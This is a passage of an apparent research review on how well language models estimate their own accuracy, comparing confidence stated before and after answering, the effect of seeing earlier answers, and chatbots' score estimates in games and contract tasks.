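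The middle column helps separate the effects of AFCE's two changes, which are asking about ten questions instead of one and asking for the estimate separately from the answers. For GPT-4o, about half the improvement came from asking about ten questions together. For Claude 3 Sonnet, that change alone made calibration worse, so the whole improvement came from separating the estimate from the answers.

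AFCE did worse than the ordinary method on easy questions. Llama 3 got 90% of the college biology questions right, and its ECE was 0.014 with the ordinary method but 0.171 with AFCE. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 0.042 and 0.171. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.061 on high-school biology but did not rise on college biology. Models usually state confidence between 80% and 100%, which is about right when they answer 90% of questions correctly.

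This suggests that AFCE works partly by lowering all the estimates. Xu and colleagues found that only GPT-4o's estimates clearly followed difficulty, while the other two models' estimates stayed fairly flat. AFCE gives one number for ten questions, so there is no AUROC for individual answers to show whether the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. The samples were also small, with about ten sets each for college physics and college chemistry.

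The method did carry over to questions without answer options. GPT-4o got 36% of 100 difficult factual questions right. It estimated 78% when it answered and estimated together, which was 42 points too high, and 25% with AFCE, which was 11 points too low. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers dominates the model's processing, so it falls back on a habitual level of confidence, but they have not established the mechanism.

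### Programming and terminal tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning about a costly mistake. Most models still had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

Newer and larger models did not generally make better forecasts. Among the Claude models, however, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve, though most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The apparent rise in AUROC is more interesting than the fall in overconfidence, because a model that forecast 90% for every task would become less overconfident just by solving more of them.

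*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses tasks that take many steps at a computer's command line, such as configuring a service or repairing a program. Before starting, the model sees only the task description and gives a probability of success. The researchers averaged five forecasts for each task and compared the average with the results of 32 attempts. They tested GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two small ones on TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89.

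| | TBLite: success rate | Overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The forecasts were too high on both benchmarks, but they reflected most of the difference in difficulty. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate was about 20 points lower on the harder benchmark, and its mean forecast was about 17 points lower.

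The forecasts were much less useful within a benchmark. The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had stated its own average success rate for every task, the scores would have been 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its forecasts would improve the scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, hardly different from a constant forecast, so constant overconfidence was not the only problem. Suvarna and colleagues picked out one task for which GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

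Some of the overconfidence may come from conditions the models had no information about. The forecast prompt does not describe the software that connects the model to the command line. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on TBLite ranged from 25.0% to 43.1% depending on that software. The researchers also counted runs that ended in a technical error as failures.

### Forecasts compared with confidence after answering

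Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence twice, once when they saw only the question and once when they also saw their own answer. The test consisted of 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| AUROC | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 |
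| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Only Claude's change in mathematics clearly exceeds the margins of error, which are between 0.05 and 0.09. Its forecasts in mathematics were no better than chance, but it judged its finished solutions fairly well. On the logic puzzles, Claude's confidence was if anything more informative before it answered, and its ECE rose from 0.341 before answering to 0.472 after. Reading its own argument seems to have made the model more confident without making it better at spotting errors.

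Forecasts were poorest on subjects that were probably rare in the models' training data. Native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, wrote 201 questions about events in the local news. On these questions, the forecasts GPT-5.4 made before answering had an AUROC of 0.521 and Claude's had 0.558, both close to chance. The language itself had a smaller effect. When Kale translated the ordinary trivia questions into Marathi, the ECE of the forecasts rose from 0.195 to 0.205 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.071 to 0.122 for Claude. On the local questions, it was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude. The local questions differed from the trivia in other ways too, so their subject may not explain the whole gap.

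### When the model solves the question while estimating

The main threat to the paired design is that a model may work out the answer during the forecast session. A reasoning model can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning, check the solution, and then reply with only a percentage, as instructed. The model has then judged an answer it could read, so its confidence is retrospective even though the question called for a forecast.

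When a model attempts a problem before stating its confidence, the effect on its score depends on how consistent its answers are. If the model always solves the problem or always fails it, the trial solution reveals the result of the answering session, and a high AUROC may show only that the model can check its work. If its answers vary, the trial solution can mislead it. Suppose a model solves a task in 70% of runs, recognises perfectly whether its trial solution is right, and reports 100% or 0% accordingly. The answering session is a fresh run, so one run will be right and the other wrong 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.42, twice the 0.21 the model would get by always forecasting 70%.

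The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to solve the problem when it is asked for its confidence. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) gives the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b a prompt that forbids even intermediate steps and adds, "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task." A model may disobey such an instruction, and if a company hides the model's reasoning, researchers can't read it to check.

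Researchers can also limit the length of the output. The same experiment allowed 256 tokens for each forecast, which rules out a long solution but leaves room to solve many simple problems. A model that starts reasoning anyway may run out of space before it states a number, and if this happens mostly on hard problems, the missing forecasts will bias the result. Kale limited all outputs to 450 tokens, including the worked solutions, so some solutions may have been cut off before they reached an answer. A forecast made without accounting for the limit would then look overconfident.

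A stricter remedy is to switch reasoning off. Barkan and colleagues did this by setting the reasoning budget of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to zero, which they describe as a significant limitation. Their results apply to these models without reasoning, which accounts for much of their programming ability, and the same models might forecast better or worse with it on. Researchers could allow reasoning only in the answering session, but the model would then have to forecast, without reasoning, how well it would do with reasoning.

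Experimenters can close the reasoning section before the model takes over, but only if they can write the beginning of its reply, as they can with open models. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) includes a template in which the closed section contains one sentence, to the effect that the thinking is finished. The visible text also has to begin with the number, or the model can do its reasoning there.

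None of these measures prevents a model from recalling a short fact while it reads the question. A model asked whether it knows the capital of Australia may retrieve "Canberra" while producing its estimate, without writing it out. The measures therefore work better for problems that need several written steps than for trivia.

Another approach keeps the reasoning but asks for the forecast first. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning, when the model has only the question, from confidence stated after the answer. It trains the first to match the model's chance of solving the question and the second to match whether the particular answer is correct. A single response can contain both numbers, but the method requires training, and the forecast is in the model's context while it answers.

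The last remedy is to choose tasks that a model can't complete by reasoning alone. A model can plan a repair to a large program during the forecast session, but it can't see the files or run the tests. Barkan and colleagues used such tasks in a later experiment, with reasoning switched on for some models. The drawback is that this approach requires many long runs. For the terminal tasks, 32 attempts at each of 189 tasks come to 6,048 runs per model, each in a fresh copy of the computer environment, but yield only 189 forecasts to score.

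## Experiments that hide the earlier answer or put it back

Researchers can let a model answer and then edit the conversation before asking it anything more, instead of keeping the forecast and the answer in separate sessions. They can leave the answer in, blank it out, or add other answers the model has given. If two versions differ only in whether they include the answer, any consistent difference in the model's confidence comes from seeing it.

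### A visible answer against a blank

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran their main experiment on Gemma 3 12B. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then repeated this exchange. Half the versions kept the model's reply ("My answer is b"), and the other half replaced it with "My answer is xx" and a note explaining the blank.

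The second prompt also included advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another language model. It gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%, and an answer that agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out as "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer. The experiment had 36 versions, combining two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy, and Gemma went through 2,000 questions in each.

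Replacing the earlier answer with a blank doesn't return the model to the state it was in before it answered, because the prompt still shows that it gave an answer, though not which one. If the model then gives a different answer, this "change of mind" is a disagreement between two runs, which random sampling would sometimes produce anyway.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b" after the words "My answer is:". These probabilities were too extreme, so they applied a temperature of 3.3, which turns a raw 98% into about 76%. On 40,000 separate questions, the adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. They then tracked the model's confidence in its first choice, even when it switched to the other option.

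| Gemma 3 12B | Changes of mind, answer hidden | Changes of mind, answer shown | Confidence error, answer hidden | Confidence error, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | about 12% | 0% | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Advice agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Advice opposes | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

The 12% follows from the average and the other two rows. The confidence error is the average of the model's final confidence minus an ideal observer's, so a positive number means overconfidence.

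When the model could see its earlier answer, it changed its mind much less often, and its confidence in its first choice was 0.21 higher. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. The bias is clearest in the comparison without advice, where seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet it never switched and became overconfident by 21 points.

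With no advice and its first answer hidden, the model switched to the other answer on the second run more often when its initial confidence was lower. This happened because the same weights produced similar probabilities both times.

### What the ideal observer does

The ideal observer starts with the model's initial confidence and uses Bayes' rule to revise it in light of the advice. Suppose the model is 80% sure of b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy answers a. The chance that b is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance that a is right and the adviser is correct is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The new confidence in b is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so the model should keep its answer.

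When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example, its confidence would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, and it would switch its answer to a. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.10 times as far as it should have.

Gemma even followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose answers carried no information. It switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. This threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and to 96% for one with 70%.

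Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But simple deference would also make a model overreact to agreement, and Gemma hardly did. When its answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The boost and the overreaction to opposing advice were both large but mostly cancelled, leaving a final error of only 0.086.

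The error of 0.001 in the first row means only that average confidence stayed the same when the answer was hidden, because the ideal observer keeps its initial confidence when it gets no advice. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in this measure. The error does not measure how well confidence matched accuracy, which for Gemma was good but not perfect, with an ECE of 0.09.

### Wrong answers, invented cities and another model's answer

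A model might keep a visible answer simply by copying it. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, averaged over the kinds of advice, and changed its own right answer in 8.8%, so it was clearly reading the question again. But it also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, which suggests the visible answer still had some influence.

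Another possible explanation is that models rely more on text in their context than on facts stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 city-latitude pairs in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context along with the earlier answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible, in 17.2% of cases compared with 33.2% when it was hidden. The gap is somewhat smaller than in the main experiment, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the difference is statistically significant.

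The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards an answer only when the answer is its own.

Besides changing the name of the answer's author, this control added a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so the warning alone may have made Gemma discount the other model's answer. Better support comes from the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which stated confidence rose when an answer appeared as the model's own reply, even if the model would not have chosen it.

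### Other models

| | Fewer changes of mind with answer shown | Rise in confidence with answer shown | Effect of opposing advice, ideal = 1 | Confidence error, hidden, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 | 2.58 | +0.001 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.20 | 3.40 | −0.079 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 | 2.44 | −0.154 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | not measured | not measured | not measured |

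OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the researchers could measure only its choices. They made the question harder for both OpenAI models by moving the two latitudes closer together, which kept accuracy near 78%.

All four models kept their earlier answer more often when they could see it, but the size of the effect depended on the advice. When the advice opposed its answer, o1-preview switched in 81.8% of cases with the answer hidden and 36.2% with it shown. For GPT-4o, seeing the answer made little difference: it switched in 87.9% of cases with the answer hidden and 83.8% with it shown. A small chat model from DeepSeek switched more often when the advice agreed with its answer than when it disagreed, and the researchers did not analyse that model further.

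Only Gemma 3 12B had an error of almost zero with the answer hidden. The other two models in the last column lost confidence in their first choice. Part of this drop may be noise. A model usually chooses the option it happens to rate higher at the time, so its confidence in that option will on average be lower when it is asked again with slightly different wording.

Gemma 3 12B also showed the pattern on harder factual questions with four options. The researchers fitted a statistical model to those results, and it predicted Gemma's confidence and answer switching on mathematics problems fairly closely.

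### Token probabilities are not statements

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in this experiment from token probabilities and did not have the models state it. The probability of writing "b" also determines whether the model answers b. If seeing an earlier "b" makes the model more likely to write "b" again, the measured confidence rises automatically, whether or not the model would report greater certainty in words. The control with wrong answers rules out blind copying, but not a weaker tendency to repeat the visible answer. Stated confidence could respond differently, and testing it requires asking the models for a number.

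Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, asked models for a confidence rating with and without an answer in view. In one version, the model reads a question and rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it can answer correctly, without answering. In the other, it answers in one turn and rates its confidence in that answer in the next. The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, with between 3 and 13 billion parameters, on trivia questions and on MMLU.

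| AUROC of stated confidence | Trivia, no answer | Trivia, answer in view | MMLU, no answer | MMLU, answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.591 | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.590 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.582 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.742 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.653 | 0.736 | 0.544 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.631 | 0.687 | 0.519 | 0.629 |

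On trivia, seeing the answer helped three models, clearly hurt two and made almost no difference to Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it helped five of the six, but their confidence was close to useless without the answer and not much better with it. All the models were overconfident in both conditions. One prompt concerns the model's ability and the other a particular answer, so visibility may not explain every gap in the table.

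In a second test, Liu and colleagues placed either a relevant passage or an unrelated one before each trivia question, and counted how often a model stated higher confidence with the relevant passage. Across four models, the average was 78.6% when the model had not answered and 65.9% when it had. The unrelated passages also made the models less accurate, so lower confidence was the right response. After answering, the models were apparently less likely to lower their confidence when the passage was no help.

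However, the measure counts a tie as a failure, so a model that states 95 both times scores the same as one that gives the wrong passage higher confidence. The drop may therefore partly reflect models giving the same high number whenever they could see an answer. When the unhelpful passage was on the right subject but contained a false answer, the models gave the true passage higher confidence only about 20% of the time, whether or not they could see their own answer.

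### Showing a model several of its own answers

One earlier answer contains little information that the model couldn't get by answering again, but several answers from separate runs show how consistent the model is. For example, a model might face equal numbers of two kinds of two-choice question, and get the first kind right in 95% of runs and the second in 55%, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If two runs on a question agree, the shared answer is right about 85% of the time. If they disagree, each answer is right half the time. Seeing both answers would therefore give useful information to a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart.

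Kadavath and colleagues tested this with P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. In the basic version, the model sees one of its own answers and judges it. In the extended version, it first sees five of its answers, under the heading "Here are some brainstormed ideas", and then judges one of them. For a question about who was the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

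The extra answers clearly improved the model's judgement on trivia, arithmetic and filling in the last word of a passage, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Repeated answers are easy to count when they are names or numbers, but two correct programs may share few lines. In a separate analysis, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote several different correct programs for one task, so variation among programs was a poor sign that a model couldn't do the task.

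The prompt may have taught the model to count how often the proposed answer appears in the list. In each of its six worked examples, the proposed answer is true if it appears three times and false if it appears once. A model could learn this rule without judging whether any answer is correct. The researchers also used a version with 20 examples from the test material, and this version did best on most tasks. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones.

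Models estimated P(True) less accurately for their own answers than for those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible. Showing the model alternative answers can lower its confidence in one that looks fine in isolation.

### Describing the range of answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can tell how their answers vary without seeing them. The researchers asked each model to describe all the answers it might give to a question and how likely each was. If a model's answers varied, a good description might be "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille".

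Their measure, SelfReflect, checks a description against 50 answers from the same model. The researchers take a fresh answer, hide one word, and ask a second model to guess it, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. If the description contains the same information as the answers, the second model will give possible words similar probabilities both times. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many words and questions, so lower is better.

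They compared descriptions the model wrote on its own with summaries it wrote after reading 10 or 20 of its answers. As a baseline, they also scored the model's single most likely answer, with no mention of alternatives. The table shows four of the 20 models. The two reasoning models always reasoned before describing their range of answers.

| SelfReflect score, in thousandths | Most likely answer | Description, no samples | Description after reasoning, no samples | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
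|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 96 | – | 108 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | – | 104 | 90 | 89 |

Most models did worse at describing the range of answers they might give, without seeing samples, than if they had ignored the alternatives. After reading 20 of their own answers, all but the smallest did better than this baseline. Qwen2.5 72B summarised its answers about as well as people did (88 against 90), so the difficulty is in finding the alternatives rather than summarising them.

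The descriptions failed partly because the models invented alternatives. For 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B reasoned and then listed several possible answers, even though its sampled answers all agreed. Someone reading such a description would wrongly think the model was undecided.

SelfReflect measures how closely a description matches the model's answers, which may all be wrong. Still, on one set of questions, 76.0% of the summaries based on samples contained the true answer, compared with 74.1% of the descriptions written after reasoning and 71.3% of the single answers. The summaries were also shorter than the descriptions written after reasoning, so their advantage did not come just from listing more possibilities.

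### Reasoning as a substitute for samples

A reasoning model can itself produce alternative answers before it settles on one. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether this improves stated confidence. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before giving an answer and its confidence as a percentage. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait," to make it continue.

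For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They had the model answer ten times without reasoning, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and highest if all ten differ. Ten short answers together were about as long as 200 tokens of reasoning.

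| | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

Across all 270 questions, between 100 and 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.56 to 0.80. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. The results on factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning greatly improved this separation while barely changing the model's accuracy. In mathematics, reasoning also doubled the number of right answers, which makes the AUROC figures harder to compare because the model was judging a different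 set of answers.

Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to list the answers DeepSeek had considered and predict which one it would give. The uncertainty of these predictions identified DeepSeek's mistakes almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851 at the longest reasoning length. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek's stated confidence mostly summarises the alternatives it has written down, and that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty.

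The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. An outside reader can do well from the text even if DeepSeek also uses information that isn't in it. The correlation between the two uncertainty scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on individual questions. Liu and colleagues could also use the models' activations to predict whether an answer was right, usually better than they could from the models' stated confidence. Some models therefore contain such information, even if their stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

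Reasoning also doesn't faithfully reproduce independent sampling, because a model writes each alternative with the earlier ones in view. In the SelfReflect experiment, the same distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned and then described its range of answers worse than the baseline did. The two results are compatible, because a model can lower its confidence on the right questions without knowing which other answers it would have given, or how often.

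### New evidence or an anchor

One explanation for all these results is that restored answers give a model evidence it lacked. Another is that they anchor it, making it more confident in whatever answer it is shown. If the answers serve as evidence, they should raise confidence more when they are right than when they are wrong, whereas anchoring would raise it in both cases.

Kumaran and colleagues found an effect close to anchoring in Gemma. The model's earlier answer was a single letter, drawn at random from probabilities that it could compute again from the question, so seeing the letter was no reason to be more confident. They suggest that the model treats its answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. People behaved similarly in an experiment that Kumaran and colleagues cite. Participants first judged the general direction of a field of moving dots, and their later estimates of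 the exact direction were biased towards that judgement.

Treating an answer this way makes more sense for a model such as o1-preview, which reasons at length before it replies, because the answer is all that remains once the reasoning is gone. But the earlier run was no more likely to be right than a new one, so the answer deserves extra confidence only if a fresh attempt agrees with it.

The studies that restore several answers fit the evidence explanation better. In the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, the model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the prompt did not present the "brainstormed ideas" as the model's own. Podolak and Verma found that confidence fell mainly on wrong answers. A list of alternatives can give a model reasons to doubt its answer, which a single restored answer can't do. But if a model makes the same mistake in every run, seeing five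 copies of that mistake will only raise its confidence.

A visible answer can influence a model greatly even when it isn't the model's own earlier reply. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models 158 altered puzzles in Chinese, sometimes with the correct answer in the prompt. Ten models scored an average of 28% without the answer and 85% with it. The models mentioned the supplied answer in only about a fifth of their responses. Relying on a correct answer is sensible, and the researchers did not measure confidence, so this doesn't show that the models were anchored.

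In other conditions, the researchers also gave five of the models written reasoning that led to the correct answer, with the answer masked. These models got 58% right, compared with 29% when they saw only the puzzle. They still got 46% right after the researchers removed every sentence that gave the answer away. Blanking out a single letter, as Kumaran and colleagues did, therefore hides the answer only if the conversation contains no reasoning.

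## Keeping a record of earlier answers and results in the conversation

A conversation with many questions builds up a record of the model's answers. By the twentieth question, the model can read its nineteen earlier answers in the context when someone asks how well it is doing. Some records also include the results, meaning whether each answer was right.

Of earlier answers and results, only the results are direct evidence of accuracy. A model facing a new kind of task might consider success rates of 80% and 40% equally likely, so it should forecast a 60% chance of solving the next task. If it then solves one of five tasks and sees the results, it should be 98% sure of the lower rate and forecast 41%, because that outcome is about 40 times more probable at the lower rate. If it can see its five attempts but not their results, its forecast should stay at 60% unless it finds mistakes when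 rereading the attempts.

Even without results, earlier answers can provide indirect evidence of accuracy. Two answers may contradict each other, or the model may have rated its confidence after each one. Ten answers rated at 70% give an estimate of seven right, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of the ratings. Seeing earlier answers can also mislead a model. Even a single visible answer made Gemma 3 12B much more confident in its choice.

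### Estimating a score without seeing the results

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots that were available for free between late 2023 and early 2025, all now several generations old. In one study, 164 people and two chatbots that each played 30 times guessed what quick sketches depicted. Players began with five practice sketches and learned the correct word for each. They then forecast how many of the next 20 they would get right, made the 20 guesses without feedback, and rated their confidence in each guess. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right.

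| Drawing game, out of 20 | Score | Forecast | Estimate afterwards | Average error of forecast | Average error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |

The last two columns give the average gap, in either direction, between each player's estimate and actual score. People's estimates became more accurate after the task, while both chatbots became less accurate because they raised their estimates. Gemini got about one of 20 sketches right, then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

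The meaning of this result depends on what the chatbots could still read at the end. The article does not explicitly say that each game took place in one conversation, but it treats each conversation as equivalent to one human participant. In the Psychonomic Society's podcast episode *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Cash says the researchers used the ordinary chat window and went from instructions and practice through to the final estimate. The sketches, guesses and confidence ratings were therefore probably still in the context when the researchers asked for that estimate. The only results in it were those from the practice round.

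Those practice results should have been enough for Gemini to predict a lower score. If the practice sketches were as hard as the rest, Gemini would have got all five wrong in about 79% of its games. The correct words were in its context, yet it still predicted ten out of 20. In most games, then, Gemini probably had a record of getting every practice sketch wrong and made little use of it.

Gemini's ratings of individual guesses were more informative than its totals. They separated right guesses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.79 for people. Gemini's figure is imprecise because the model got only about 28 of its 600 guesses right.

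Oppenheimer, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, says that AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully". Cash and colleagues suggest that people improved because they remembered how easy or hard each guess had felt, and that chatbots have no such feelings to draw on. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a chatbot that misreads a sketch will probably misread it again when it looks back, so its list of guesses gives it no reason to lower its estimate.

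### The trivia games

In early 2025 the researchers ran two trivia games with 110 people and 100 runs of each chatbot. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score 11 out of 22 in the first game and 15 out of 30 in the second. The first game asked about facts that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The second asked about unpublished data from an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades. It had three rounds of ten questions, with a separate forecast and estimate for each round.

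| | First game, out of 22: score | Forecast | Estimate afterwards | Second game, out of 30: score | Forecast | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
| Gemini Flash (1.5, then 2.0) | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
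| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

People's estimates of their own performance did not clearly improve after either game. After the first game, they estimated that they had done worse than chance, and their average error was about the same as before. After the second, their average error fell from 4.84 to 4.28, a change small enough to be random variation. People scored close to chance in both games, so they may have had little useful experience to draw on.

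Among the chatbots, Haiku's estimates were more accurate than its forecasts in both games, and Gemini's were less accurate in both. Sonnet's were more accurate in the first game and less accurate in the second. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots mostly fail to learn from doing a task, with Haiku as a possible exception.

The direction of the changes suggests that even the improvements may not be learning. Across the drawing and trivia games, ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised their estimates every time they played, though ChatGPT barely did so in the trivia games. Haiku lowered its estimate both times. Sonnet's estimate became more accurate when its forecast had been too low and less accurate when its forecast had been about right. Haiku had been overconfident in both games, so lowering its estimate made it more accurate each time. A chatbot that always moved its estimate in the same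 direction, whatever answers it had given, would produce this pattern.

A model can still estimate its accuracy well without seeing its results. In an earlier study, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games for nine weeks. Before any of the games had taken place, it estimated that it would get 67.1% right on average, and it got 66.4%. Its estimate hardly changed from week to week, while its score had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With about 15 games a week, luck alone would cause that much variation, so a steady estimate was reasonable.

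### Learning which contracts to decline

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models a record that included results. Each model acted as a programming contractor and received nine offers in sequence, each for one Python task from BigCodeBench. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, learned whether the code passed the tests, and gained or lost one dollar. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the context.

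The researchers fixed the success rate at 50% by choosing from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed a few substitute tasks. Each trial had nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, and the researchers built one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders. A model that accepts every contract has an expected profit of zero, as does one that declines every contract. A model that forecasts perfectly would make an average of 50 cents per contract.

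The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline offers, and their profits rose a lot over the nine contracts. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as at the start and made almost no profit. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, with average forecasts of success above 50%, although they could complete only half the contracts.

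The instructions told the models to remember their past successes and failures, and explained that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore shows which models could apply this advice, but not whether they would have made this inference unprompted. The record also doesn't show whether a model could have fulfilled the contracts it declined, so a model that became too cautious would get no evidence of its mistake.

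### Why profit rose without better discrimination

The successful models made more money mainly by accepting fewer contracts. For most models, AUROC improved only slightly between the first contract and the ninth. It fell for several smaller models and did not improve for Sonnet 3.5.

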